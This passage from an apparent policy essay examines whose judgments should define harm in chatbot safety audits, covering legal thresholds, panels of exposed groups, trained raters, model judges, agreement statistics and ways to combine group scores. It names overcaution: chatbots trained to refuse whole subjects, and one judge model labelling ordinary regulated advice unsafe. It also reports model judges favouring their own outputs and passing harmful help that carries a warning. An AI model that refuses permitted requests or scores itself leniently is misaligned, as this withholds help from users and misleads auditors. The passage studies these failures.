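Section 7 of the Australian Act fits chatbots badly because it depends on intention. Its definition of an internet service is broad enough to include many of them, and material counts even if only one user can see it. But the Administrative Review Tribunal held that the relevant intention is that of the person who posted the material. If a man asks a chatbot for a cruel poem about his former wife and sends it to her, his intention counts. But if a chatbot adds a joke about fake claimants to a disabled user's benefits advice, probably nobody intended to hurt that user. The lower threshold that the statutory review proposed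 wouldn't solve this problem, because it would still require an intended effect. The New Zealand offence has the same gap.

Australia's Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care on 25 November 2026. It requires services, including AI chatbot providers, to address risks from their content, features and tools, according to Telecompaper's *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care legislation for online platforms*. Smalley (2026), in *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms*, adds that they must carry out written risk assessments every year. Such a duty shouldn't depend on finding a person who meant to cause harm.

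Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Chatbot Emotional Intimacy Ban Bill Passes House* (2026) reported that the House of Representatives had added a provision on chatbots that simulate emotional intimacy and encourage a child to depend on them "in place of human relationships". The children most exposed to these chatbots may be poor judges of the harm. A thirteen-year-old who has stopped seeing friends because she prefers a companion app may rate the app very highly. An auditor should still interview her, but would also need evidence from parents or clinicians, or records of how her habits have changed.

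The UK's 2023 Act, as passed, covers search services and services where users can encounter each other's content. A chatbot that searches the web can fall within it, but one that only holds private conversations doesn't fit either category well. In September 2026, ministers told Parliament they were planning further steps to protect children online (Hansard, *Online Safety*, 2026).

### What exposed people know, and what they pay

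The first reason to ask the people most exposed is that they notice abuse others miss. The Commonwealth of Australia's review describes online trolls who disguise their attacks with coded images or phrases. It also reports that Samantha Lilly, a woman of short stature, found photographs of herself online that strangers had taken at the supermarket and near her gym. A rater who saw only a picture of a woman shopping would have nothing to report. Someone of short stature might recognise this kind of picture at once, because the group that shared such pictures invited members to call in when they saw "something small".

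This argument is about knowledge, and an auditor can test it. The auditor could ask a general panel and a panel from the group concerned to judge an output, explain its coded meaning to everyone, and ask again. If their judgments converge, the panels had disagreed mainly because the exposed group knew more. If the gap remains, they probably disagree about how much the insult matters, and further explanation won't settle which panel should decide.

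The other reason is that exposed people are the ones harmed by a wrong decision. If an auditor passes a system that mocks disabled claimants, people who never claim a benefit lose nothing, but some disabled people may stop using the service, even if it is the easiest way to find out what they are owed. The review cites international surveys of women journalists in which 48% said that online abuse had led them to censor themselves and 22% said they had closed media accounts. These figures suggest that leaving abuse online also restricts speech, so a more tolerant standard may not always protect it, though they don't show that the journalists were better at recognising abuse.

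As in broadcasting, complaints are a poor guide to what people think. The review found that public figures were often reluctant to report abuse, and that some athletes said nothing because they didn't want to distract their team. Community groups also described reporting as a burden. A paid panel would be fairer, though its members would still have to spend their working day reading insults about themselves. Auditors should keep the sessions short and let members skip material.

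### Could one group veto what everyone may read?

Any standard based on the judgments of the people most offended gives them power over everyone else. During the Commonwealth of Australia's review, some people worried that complaint schemes could be used to censor religious commentary or as weapons in political arguments. The same worry applies to a chatbot that summarises the dispute over gender identity. Some transgender readers may find one way of describing a transgender man offensive, and some religious readers may object to the alternative. If an objection from either group is enough to fail the system, it cannot pass with either wording.

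The problem grows with the number of groups. Suppose an auditor consults ten groups and fails an output if any panel rejects it. If each panel has a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a harmless output, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one will do so is

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%.

The "ordinary reasonable person" wording gives some protection because it excludes reactions that are unusual even within the group, and the requirement to consider artistic or scientific merit gives a little more. But neither stopped Elston's post from counting as offensive. Only the requirement of intended serious harm protected it, and the Administrative Review Tribunal wrote that without that requirement, section 7 would be "a broadly available censorship tool". This is a strong reason for caution about the review's proposal, even for those who think Elston's post was cruel.

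Companies may also remove more content than the law requires. The Queensland Council for Civil Liberties' *Digital Duty of Care* argues that the threat of fines will lead them to remove content when in doubt. An AI company could do the same by training its chatbot to refuse whole subjects. Refusals also harm people, such as a gay teenager who wants a frank answer about relationships, so an audit should ask exposed groups about unhelpful refusals as well as insults.

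### A group is not one person

The video at issue in the *Baumgarten* case criticised what its maker called gender ideology in primary schools. She was bisexual, according to *Celine v eSafety Commissioner*, an account by the Free Speech Union, a campaign group. Neither she nor an organisation that wanted the video removed can be assumed to speak for other bisexual people. Relying on the single reaction of an imagined person in the target's position hides such disagreements.

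Surveying a random sample of the people targeted can reveal disagreements among them. Suppose 60 of 100 randomly chosen disabled adults call a chatbot's joke degrading and 40 don't. The true share is probably between 50% and 70%, so the auditor knows that the objection is common but far from universal. If the auditor had consulted only one charity, they would have had a single answer and no way to tell whether most disabled people agreed with it. Charities can still help by explaining what a phrase means or finding people to recruit.

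### Who picks the groups?

Cook was a transgender man, a health worker, an activist and a member of an international panel. The official emphasised that he was transgender, while one of the psychiatrists gave weight to the attack on his professional work. A reasonable person in the position of a public official might expect harsh criticism, so the choice of description could affect the verdict even when the target is one named person.

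Identifying the people targeted is harder with a chatbot, because many of its outputs have no named target. Lawmakers can supply a list of groups to consider. The Commonwealth of Australia's review proposed defining online hate by characteristics such as race, religion, age, sex, gender identity and disability, and expected disability to cover people of short stature. A list makes the auditor's choice less arbitrary, but it favours groups that lawmakers already know about. Someone who is poor or recently bereaved may be very exposed to a manipulative chatbot without belonging to any listed group.

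The abandoned UK draft suggests a better starting point, which is to let the content determine the group. A joke about claimants would be rated by people who claim the benefit, and advice on fasting by people with a history of eating disorders, whether or not the output mentions them. Similarly, the relevant group under the EU's deepfake rule is the part of the foreseeable audience that the content may deceive. An auditor would still have to use judgment, but could record the reason for choosing each group before seeing any ratings, which would make it harder to add or drop a group to get the desired result.

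### What a serious-harm threshold can settle

A threshold for serious harm lets an auditor give exposed people a large say without counting every objection as a failure. Suppose 70% of disabled raters find the joke offensive, but only 3% say it would cause them lasting distress or make them give up their claim. The joke would easily fail a rule based on offence but pass one based on serious harm to the typical disabled person.

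The Administrative Review Tribunal held that serious distress involves more than being upset but need not amount to a psychiatric illness. It looked for a significant decline in how someone copes with daily life, along with either thoughts of self-harm or some persistence. An auditor could turn this into questions about sleep, work or whether a person stopped seeking help, which would be more informative than a general question about offence. It would be better to put these questions to users who had received such replies, because people aren't always good at predicting their own distress.

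Thresholds work less well when the harm builds up. If one reply in four contains a joke about claimants, someone who asks about benefits every week will see about 13 such jokes in a year, on top of similar ones from other people. Raters who judge each reply separately might never call any of the jokes serious. The auditor would have to show them a year's worth of replies, much as the Australian review called for the regulator to take cumulative harm into account.

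The number of people who receive the joke also matters. If 100,000 disabled people receive it, the 3% who would be seriously affected are 3,000 people. A regulator applying a test based on the typical member of the group would ignore them, but one applying a test like the UK's could reasonably call 3,000 an appreciable number.

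## The case for trained assessors and model judges

Users, the national public and exposed groups are worth asking because they have their own standards, whereas trained assessors have to set theirs aside and apply a written policy. Social media companies moderate posts this way because moderators who relied on their own standards would reach different decisions about identical posts. In many AI evaluations, a model judge now applies the policy instead, and it can score tens of thousands of outputs quickly and cheaply.

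### From policy to label

The policy defines each category of harm, with examples and rules for borderline cases. Raters study it, practise on sample outputs and discuss where their answers differ. They then rate outputs independently. When they disagree, a senior reviewer picks the final label, a step called *adjudication*. If the same disagreement keeps recurring, the policy's writers revise it.

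In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish prescriptive annotation, in which raters apply a policy, from descriptive annotation, in which they give their own opinions. If two people disagree about a joke in a descriptive survey, both may be right about what they think, so the auditor should keep both answers. When raters are supposed to apply a policy, disagreement means that someone has misapplied it or that the policy is unclear.

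### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of outputs that two raters label the same way. But two raters who each call 90% of outputs harmless will agree on most of them by luck. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of outputs on which the raters agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

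Suppose two raters label 100 outputs. Each calls 30 of them harmful, and they agree on 80 (20 harmful and 60 harmless). Chance alone would produce agreement on 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 58% of the outputs, so

κ = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52.

The same raters then label 100 outputs from a safer system. Each calls 10 harmful, with no overlap, so they still agree on 80, all of which they both label harmless. Chance agreement is now 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82%, and kappa falls to −0.11. An auditor who reported "80% agreement" for both systems would hide that the raters did not agree on any harmful output from the second.

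Cohen's kappa compares two raters. For larger panels, researchers use Fleiss' kappa or Krippendorff's alpha, which also correct for chance and have similar scales.

### What high agreement means

Röttger and colleagues ran an experiment that shows what can make labelers agree. They randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20 and asked everyone to label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

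| Instructions | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether you personally feel the post is hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Because people were randomly assigned to groups, the guidelines probably caused the higher agreement. The short definition produced no more agreement than asking for personal opinions, so a policy has to be detailed to have this effect.

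A kappa of 0.78 shows that people could follow these guidelines, but the guidelines could still be wrong about what is hateful. Raters would probably agree even more if they were told to flag every post that contains a question mark. Two companies could write opposite rules about jokes that mock benefit claimants, train their raters well, and both report a kappa of 0.9.

### What trained assessors offer

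Consistency is still valuable because an auditor needs to apply the same standard in both years to tell whether this year's chatbot is safer than last year's. But public tolerance changes, as the New Zealand surveys of broadcast language showed. A written policy, like the average-consumer test, also lets a company know the rule before it releases a system.

Training also helps with harms that lay people can't see. Almost any reader of the chatbot's reply about a disability benefit would notice the joke about fake claimants, but only someone who knows the eligibility rules would notice that the reply gets them wrong, and that mistake could harm a claimant far more.

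Assessors can take their standards from human rights law rather than from the preferences of the company or the majority. Under the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), the severity of a harm depends on how grave it is (its scale), how many people it affects (its scope) and the limits on restoring victims to their earlier position (its irremediable character). The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA*, a non-binding method for assessing AI systems that its Committee of Ministers approved in February 2025, uses similar concepts and adds probability.

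An assessor applying these criteria would rank the wrong rules in the benefit reply as more severe than the joke, even if a lay panel had complained only about the joke. The wrong rules could leave a disabled person without an income, and if the person misses a deadline, the loss may be permanent. The joke may reach just as many people, but it is less serious for most of them.

The criteria include no rule for weighing a grave harm to ten people against a mild one to a million, so the policy still has to set one. The criteria are also less useful for judging offence, because human rights law protects a good deal of offensive speech.

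### Three psychiatrists

Expertise doesn't guarantee agreement. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three certified psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot responses to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists had practised together for 90 minutes and used a shared rubric to rate eight factors on a five-point scale.

The researchers measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in ratings reflects real differences between the responses. The correlation ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the eight factors, and values below 0.40 are usually considered poor. With all the factors pooled, only about 27% of the variation came from the responses, and the rest came from disagreement between the psychiatrists and from measurement error. The psychiatrists disagreed more about responses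 involving hallucinations or suicidal thoughts than about those involving ADHD.

The lowest score was for "boundaries", meaning how clearly the chatbot explained its limits. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2 on this factor, including 163 of the 170 that a colleague gave a 4. In interviews, the stricter psychiatrist explained giving high marks only if the chatbot explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. The colleague was satisfied if the chatbot suggested professional help and didn't claim to offer therapy.

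Jafari and colleagues conclude that better measurement can't resolve such differences, because they reflect competing clinical philosophies. They seem right about the philosophies, but a better rubric could easily raise the reliability score. If it said "give at most 2 unless the chatbot states that it is an AI", all three psychiatrists could follow it, and reliability on this factor would probably jump. But whoever wrote the rubric would have settled the dispute by siding with one of them. Three psychiatrists are also too few to show how common each view is in the profession.

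### Whoever writes the policy chooses the values

The main objection to trained assessors is that they apply a standard set by the people who wrote the policy, who may be a few employees of the company under audit. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to decide which belief the guidelines express, and that this process can disregard minority views if marginalised people have no part in it. Recruiting a diverse panel of assessors afterwards changes little if they all have to apply the same rule.

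Supporters of trained assessors and model judges argue that a written policy makes the standard visible, so people can review and challenge it. This is an advantage over a survey. A disabled reader can explain what is wrong with the rule "jokes about benefit fraud are acceptable unless they name a person", but a panel's score of 1.2 out of 4 for a joke gives them no reasoning to dispute. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that raters also record which guideline each label relies on. A critic could then trace a bad label to a particular rule or show that the rater misread it.

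The reply works only if the policy is public and somebody has to answer objections to it, and neither is guaranteed. Röttger and colleagues mention, for example, that a whistleblower shared Facebook's 300 pages of moderation guidelines in 2021. Even a public policy has gaps, and raters fill them with their own judgment, which outsiders can't inspect. An auditor could publish the policy before rating starts, invite comments from the groups it affects, and give reasons for accepting or rejecting each comment.

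### How crowds and trained raters respond to severity

*Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) compared trained raters with crowd raters on AI-generated images. Five trained raters followed guidelines to label each image "safe" or "unsafe". On average, about four of the five gave the same answer. Crowd raters scored the images from 0 (not harmful) to 4 (completely harmful) according to their own views. The researchers divided them into 30 groups by ethnicity, age and gender, such as Black men of Generation Z. The crowd raters' opinions varied widely, and an image made for the prompt "stubbed toe nothing gory" received every score from 0 to 4.

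The researchers tested whether a group's higher scores corresponded to more severe harm. Nobody can observe true severity, so they used the trained raters' labels as a reference and calculated two measures, each from 0 to 1.

*Monotonic precision area* tests whether each step up the scale means something. For each crowd score, the researchers found the share of the trained raters' labels that were "unsafe". The measure rewards a share that rises from one score to the next. Two invented groups show how it works:

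| Crowd score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Monotonic precision area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A: share "unsafe" | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 0.60 |
| Group B: share "unsafe" | 10% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 80% | 0.47 |

A score of 4 means the same in both groups. But in group B, scores of 1, 2 and 3 are interchangeable, so an auditor who treated a 3 as worse than a 1 would be mistaken.

*Weighted recall area* measures how well a group can tell unsafe images from safe ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen image labelled unsafe got a higher crowd score than a randomly chosen image labelled safe.

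Measured against the trained raters' labels, the Latinx and East Asian groups had the lowest monotonic precision areas, but they separated safe from unsafe images about as well as the others. An auditor could therefore rely on these groups to spot violations but should be careful about reading much into the difference between their 2s and 3s. The results also depended on the kind of harm:

| Monotonic precision area | Sexual content | Violence | Bias |
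|---|---|---|---|
| White raters | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Black raters | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| South Asian raters | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| East Asian raters | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Latinx raters | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.21 |

The type of harm affected the scores more than the raters' ethnicity did. For bias, every group scored about 0.2. Lay people may miss bias that the guidelines taught trained raters to recognise, or the guidelines may define bias in a way that few people share. The measure can't distinguish these explanations because it treats the trained raters' labels as correct.

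Mishra and colleagues then compared each group's scores with those of the rest of the crowd instead of the trained raters. The Black groups now came last on both measures. They had not stood out in this way against the trained raters, and the researchers suggest this may be because the guidelines covered harms to historically marginalised groups that the wider crowd overlooked. This is some of the better evidence that a careful policy can protect a minority from being outvoted.

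It also shows that screening raters for quality can exclude whole groups. An auditor who kept only the groups that best tracked severity would drop Latinx and East Asian raters under one reference and Black raters under the other. Mishra and colleagues warn against using their measures to exclude groups and recommend choosing the most responsive raters within each group.

### Giving the policy to a model

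A model judge receives the policy in its prompt, reads an output and returns a label, often with a short explanation. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of published research, reports that judges can prefer longer answers, favour an answer because of its place in the list, or rate their own outputs too highly. The survey examined 33 papers that used model judges in several languages or in languages with little training data. Most relied on a single judge, and only one combined the verdicts of several.

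Government AI safety institutes from several countries tested a model judge in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua et al., 2026) reports that the judge's labels differed from human reviewers' labels in more than 5% of cases in six languages, including 18.9% in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu. In the most common kind of disagreement, the chatbot gave a warning followed by harmful help, and the judge accepted the response because of the warning. One prompt was about running a DNA test on a named man's lock of hair. The chatbot explained what the test would need and advised consulting a lawyer. The judge passed this response, but the human reviewer thought the detail encouraged the user to go ahead.

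The institutes used two judges in a follow-up exercise, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), and still had people check the results.

### What 18 annotators can validate

In *IndicSafe*, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) tested ten chatbots in 12 South Asian languages. They wrote 500 prompts about subjects such as caste, religion and health, and native speakers translated them. The chatbots produced 60,000 outputs, far too many for people to read, so OpenAI's GPT-4o judged each one safe, unsafe, ambiguous or a refusal. To check GPT-4o's judgments, 18 bilingual annotators labelled a sample of 3,000 outputs, and a senior reviewer decided the final labels.

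Kappa between the judge and the annotators was about 0.64, ranging from 0.57 in Nepali to 0.69 in Hindi. Agreement among the annotators was 0.67, so the judge agreed with them almost as well as they agreed with each other. This is a good result for an auditor who wants to apply this policy 60,000 times.

However, the annotators' guidelines mirrored the judge's prompt. As in the Twitter experiment, some of the agreement must come from the shared instructions, which contained debatable choices. The prompt defined a response as unsafe if it was factually incorrect, harmful, offensive, manipulative or misleading, so one label covered both mistakes and insults. Annotators had to choose "unsafe" if a response felt "60/40 unsafe", but a different author might have set the threshold at 80/20.

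Kappa also doesn't show whether a judge errs more often toward "safe" or "unsafe." In a separate check of 400 responses, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri found 33 unsafe responses that the judge had labeled safe and 15 harmless ones it had labeled unsafe. The judge therefore understated the share of unsafe responses in that sample by about 4.5 percentage points, an error that could let a system pass an audit with a strict threshold when it should have failed.

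The annotators were employees who volunteered for the task, not a random sample of the more than 1.2 billion people who speak these languages. Their labels on 3,000 outputs measured the judge's agreement with them quite precisely. Having them label 6,000 would have made that measurement more precise without adding any new annotators.

Suppose 30% of Nepali speakers would call a particular response unsafe, and two randomly chosen speakers check it. The chance that neither objects is 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%. So about half the time, a judge that passed the response would agree with both annotators, and the agreement figures would not reveal the 30% who object. Annotators who work for one organisation probably resemble each other more than two random speakers do, which makes the problem worse. If none of them came from a lower caste, an auditor could not use good agreement on prompts about caste to learn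 how lower-caste readers take the responses.

Asking the model to imitate the missing people doesn't solve this, since models have failed to reproduce the ratings of particular cultural groups. Language is also not a substitute for country. Bengali speakers, for example, live in both India and Bangladesh, which is one reason to build benchmarks country by country.

### When model judges disagree

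A panel of different models might seem safer than a single judge. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) compared six model judges on the same responses to two kinds of request. The first involved regulated advice, such as financial advice, or automated decisions about people, such as hiring. The second involved violence, crime and similar dangers.

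| English responses | Raw agreement on safety | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Regulated advice and automated decisions | 73.8% | −0.04 |
| Violence, crime and similar dangers | 92.0% | 0.60 |

Most judges called most of the advice safe, so they often gave the same label, but they agreed no better than chance about which responses were unsafe. The two raters in the earlier example similarly agreed on 80 outputs but on none of the harmful ones. The judges did much better on violence, where a chatbot's refusal is easy to recognise.

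One judge, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, called most of the advice unsafe, explaining that a language model shouldn't give such advice in regulated fields. Both that position and its opposite are reasonable. The models disagreed much as the psychiatrists did about boundaries, and a majority vote would have hidden the objection.

A judge can also be consistent without being informative. GPT-4o mini gave every advice response the same safety label in all six languages the researchers tested, and it had written those responses itself.

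Stronger models released since then may follow a policy more faithfully, which would help with errors such as missing harmful advice that comes with a warning. But it wouldn't settle whether a chatbot should estimate someone's credit score at all. If the prompt leaves that question open, the choice of judge can decide whether the system passes. An auditor should therefore write the answer into the policy and name the population or law it comes from.

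## The case for several populations with separate results

An auditor can ask several groups instead of choosing one, and publish a *disaggregated result*, which reports each group's judgments separately. Yu and colleagues favour preserving disagreement in safety benchmarks where appropriate, because a majority vote can erase minority views and mismeasure the harm to the people most exposed.

### The argument

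The case rests on three premises:

1. Groups of people differ systematically in what they judge harmful.
2. A single score hides these differences.
3. Every single score gives each group some weight, and choosing the weights means choosing whose judgments matter.

If all three are true, an auditor who publishes only a single score has made a value judgment without disclosing it. Publishing the separate results and the weights used to combine them lets others see that judgment and dispute it.

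Yu and colleagues cite an experiment in which men rated the same chatbot responses as less toxic than women did. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of research on representing varied human preferences, uses an invented example to show how a single score can completely hide such differences. In one group, 80% of people prefer option A, and in another group of the same size, 20% do. A model predicts 20% for the first group and 80% for the second, but its prediction for everyone combined is 50%, which is correct. An auditor who checked a model judge only against the average of all human raters could miss the same error.

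Counting the labels of raters outside the majority can greatly change a system's score. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) cites a task in which software for detecting toxic comments scored 0.95, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The score fell to 0.73 when those raters' labels counted too.

Any average of two groups' judgments must give each group a weight. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate-speech labels, argues that averaging "presents a value-laden judgment as if it were a fact". Its evidence comes from one dataset, and it extends the argument to AI safety benchmarks only as a hypothesis.

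*The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of how researchers collect labels, describes majority voting as one of the main points where demographic discrimination occurs, typically in favour of a Western, White, male perspective. But majority voting favours whichever view is most common on the panel, and on a panel of Indian crowdworkers that might not be the view of White men. A nationally representative panel, however, guarantees that every national minority is outnumbered.

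Averaging may also lose less information than majority voting. The experiment that Yu and colleagues cite, from *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), trained models on ratings combined in five ways. Compared with a control model, keeping every rating lowered toxicity by 0.242, averaging by 0.229, majority voting by 0.158, and requiring full consensus by 0.039. An average still reflects how strongly the dissenters objected, whereas a majority label discards that. However, the experiment tested model training, and the results could differ for an audit.

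### One set of ratings, six rules

In the opening example, groups A and B gave a system average harm scores of 0.8 and 2.4 out of 4, and the fail line was 1.5. Some aggregation rules also depend on how the individual scores are spread, so suppose they look like this:

| Score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average | 2 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 50% | 30% | 10% | 10% | 0% | 0.8 | 20% |
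| Group B | 15% | 15% | 10% | 35% | 25% | 2.4 | 70% |

Let *xᵢ* be the score from rater *i*, and *n* the number of raters. For each of the *k* groups, indexed by *j*, let *mⱼ* be its average score, *wⱼ* its share of the reference population, and *sⱼ* the share of its raters who give a score of at least 2, the lowest whole score above the fail line. Group A makes up 80% of the reference population.

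| Rule | The system fails if | Panel of 80 A and 20 B | Panel of 50 A and 50 B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Σ*xᵢ* / *n* ≥ 1.5 | 1.12, pass | 1.60, fail |
| Majority | More than half of all raters give 2 or more | 30%, pass | 45%, pass |
| Population-weighted mean | Σ*wⱼmⱼ* ≥ 1.5 | 1.12, pass | 1.12, pass |
| Equal-weight mean | Σ*mⱼ* / *k* ≥ 1.5 | 1.60, fail | 1.60, fail |
| Worst-group score | max *mⱼ* ≥ 1.5 | 2.40, fail | 2.40, fail |
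| Share of each group above the line | Any *sⱼ* > 50% | 20% and 70%, fail | 20% and 70%, fail |

With a panel of 80 and 20, the system passes under the simple mean, the majority rule and the population-weighted mean, but fails under the equal-weight mean, the worst-group score and the group shares. Recruiting a half-and-half panel changes only the simple mean's verdict, because the majority rule happens to stay below its threshold and the other rules correct for the mix of raters.

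On the half-and-half panel, the mean and the majority rule give different results. A quarter of group B gave the system a 4, which pulls the mean up, but a 4 and a 2 count the same under the majority rule.

The population-weighted mean works only if everyone belongs to exactly one group. If the auditor's groups were women and disabled people, the formula would count disabled women twice and leave out men without disabilities.

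Wu and Bodhwani compare pooled, equal-weight and worst-group averages and conclude that none "is universally correct". They argue that the choice of average should depend on what the evaluator claims to have measured. An auditor who writes that the public finds a system acceptable on average needs the population-weighted mean. The worst-group score would instead support the claim that no group finds the system unacceptable on average.

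### Seats on a jury

In 2022, most developers of software for detecting toxic comments trained it on majority labels. Gordon and colleagues proposed that the person responsible for the software should instead choose the makeup of a jury, such as six men and six women, split evenly between four ethnic groups. Their software learns from each rater's past labels to predict how that rater would score a new comment. It fills the jury with randomly chosen raters who match the specified characteristics, averages their predicted scores, and repeats the process. The verdict is the median of those averages, so one unusual jury has little influence.

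The researchers asked 18 moderators of online communities to compose juries. Non-White people had 2.9 times as much representation on these juries as on those implied by a large existing dataset, and non-binary people had 31.5 times as much. The new juries changed the classification of 14% of comments. This shows that the composition of the jury, which developers often leave implicit, affected the results, but it doesn't show that the new classifications were better.

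The software can also find the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its verdict. In the opening example, where the panel has 57 people from group A and 43 from group B, changing a single seat would be enough. An auditor who reported this would give readers a much better idea of how fragile the verdict was.

However, the software only predicts these jurors' judgments, and it can't do so for groups missing from its data. Its predictions missed individual raters' scores by an average of 0.62 points, still a substantial error, compared with 1.05 for a conventional model. An auditor could keep the assigned seats and recruit real people to fill them.

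### A regulator still needs a verdict

The obvious objection to separate results is that a regulator still has to decide whether to act, and a company still has to know whether it can release its system. If 20% of group A and 70% of group B object, someone must choose a rule for turning those percentages into a pass or a fail, which is the choice that separate reporting seemed to avoid.

This shows that an audit needs a single verdict, but it does not refute the argument for separate results, which was against making the choice without announcing it. A regulator can publish the rule for reaching a verdict in advance, and the auditor can then report both the verdict and the group results behind it. Anyone who prefers another rule can apply it to the same results.

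The verdict can also include more than "pass" or "fail". Under the EU's rules for audits of large platforms, an auditor can already conclude "positive with comments", and the comments could describe a group's objections. In Britain, the innovation charity Nesta has tried something similar with two AI tools, Magic Notes and Consult. Members of the public deliberated about each tool, and the resulting label summarised public confidence and recommended safeguards. Both developers accepted all the recommendations. Nesta also publishes a report with the developer's response, so readers can see what the developer plans to change. The label is advisory, so it would not replace a regulator's decision.

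### Who draws the boundaries

An auditor who combines group results has to decide what counts as a group, and that decision can reverse a verdict without anyone changing their mind. As Wu and Bodhwani point out, dividing a group in two increases its influence when every group has equal weight. The system in the example fails on the equal-weight mean with 1.6. If the auditor divides group A into older and younger members, each half still averaging 0.8, the result becomes

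(0.8 + 0.8 + 2.4) / 3 = 1.33,

and the system passes. A company that helped to choose the groups would have an obvious incentive to suggest this.

Worst-group rules create the opposite incentive. When an auditor divides a group, at least one part must score as high as the whole did, so dividing can raise the worst score but never lower it. The higher score sometimes reflects a real problem that was hidden in the larger group's score, but often it is only noise.

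Suppose 400 raters come from one population whose scores have a true average of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 1.2. If the auditor divides them at random into four groups of 100, the chance that at least one group's average reaches 1.5 is about 2.5%. With 16 groups of 25, it is about 83%. A critic who kept subdividing the panel could make almost any system fail.

Publishing the list of groups and the rule for combining them before collecting any ratings prevents both tricks. If an unexpected group objected strongly, the auditor could report this and test it with new raters in the next audit, without failing the system on a pattern that might be due to chance.

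A minimum group size limits the noise but can exclude the people whom separate results were supposed to protect. Researchers who measure how well AI systems work for different groups face the same problem. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) gives the example of a medical dataset with 5,000 patients, 2,689 of them women. Of these women, 620 are over 80, and only six of those 620 are Hispanic. Evaluators usually drop such small groups or merge them into a category called "other", whose members may have little in common.

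Instead of dropping a small group, the auditor can use *partial pooling*, which combines its average with the average for everyone:

estimate = λ × group average + (1 − λ) × overall average.

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1 and is larger for groups with more raters. Setting it to 1 gives the group's own average, which *SureMap* (2024), a paper on estimating results for many groups at once, describes as unbiased but poor for groups with few samples. Setting it to 0 gives every group the overall average, which is steadier but wrong for any group that truly differs. If a group's six raters average 2.4, the overall average is 1.2, and λ is 0.5, the group's estimate is 1.8.

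Partial pooling pulls the smallest groups most strongly towards the majority, which is awkward for a method meant to protect minorities. The auditor should also publish each group's unpooled average, with the number of raters and the uncertainty. If a group is too small to support a conclusion, the auditor should report that there is not enough evidence and recruit more raters from that group before the next audit.

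### What a group label leaves out

Separate scores can also encourage people to treat everyone in a crude category as if they shared one opinion. The headline "Group B finds the system harmful" would misrepresent the 30% of the group's members who scored it 0 or 1.

Even supporters of preserving disagreement accept that demographic categories have limits. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024), a paper from that school, notes that demographics only partly explain why raters disagree and that many demographic factors predict disagreement poorly. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) found that combined labels in one dataset matched moderates' judgments slightly better than those of liberals or conservatives, but the difference was not statistically significant. A broad category can also hide narrower ones that matter more. In *Whose View of Safety?* (2025),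 Generation Z raters agreed with each other barely more than with everyone else, but the Black raters among them were much more cohesive.

These findings are a reason to choose groups carefully and to publish the spread of scores within each. Where privacy allows, the auditor could also release anonymised individual ratings so other researchers can try different groupings. Reports should cover agreement too, because listing only the differences makes the groups look further apart than they are. If groups A and B gave nearly identical scores to medical advice and differed only over jokes, the report should include both facts.

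### Different rules for severe and mild harms

No single rule seems right for every harm. Under a worst-group rule, a system could fail because it mildly irritates one group, even if everyone else finds it useful. A population-weighted mean would let a large group's indifference outweigh severe harm to a small one. The auditor can avoid both problems by using the population-weighted mean for mild harms and setting a limit for each group on severe ones.

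Suppose a system fails if its population-weighted mean reaches 1.5, or if more than 10% of any group on the published list gives it a 4. The system in the example passes the first test with a mean of 1.12 but fails the second, because 25% of group B gave it a 4. If 60% of group B had given it a 2 and the other 40% a 3, the group's average would still have been 2.4, but the system would have passed both tests. The auditor could then describe the group's objections in the comments.

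This requires ratings that distinguish degrees of harm, which few safety benchmarks collect. Yu and colleagues built one that does, for chatbot conversations with American teenagers about mental health. It uses a clinical scale from 0 to 3. The researchers asked experts how much each level should count, then converted the levels to 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1, so a case at level 3 counts ten times as much as one at level 1. On an evenly spaced scale, it would count only three times as much.

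A severe-harm limit gives raters a reason to exaggerate if they know that a few scores of 4 can fail a system. Tying the top score to concrete effects, such as lost sleep or giving up a benefit claim, would make exaggeration harder. This change would not justify the 10% limit, which is as much a value choice as the weights were.

### Letting citizens draw the line

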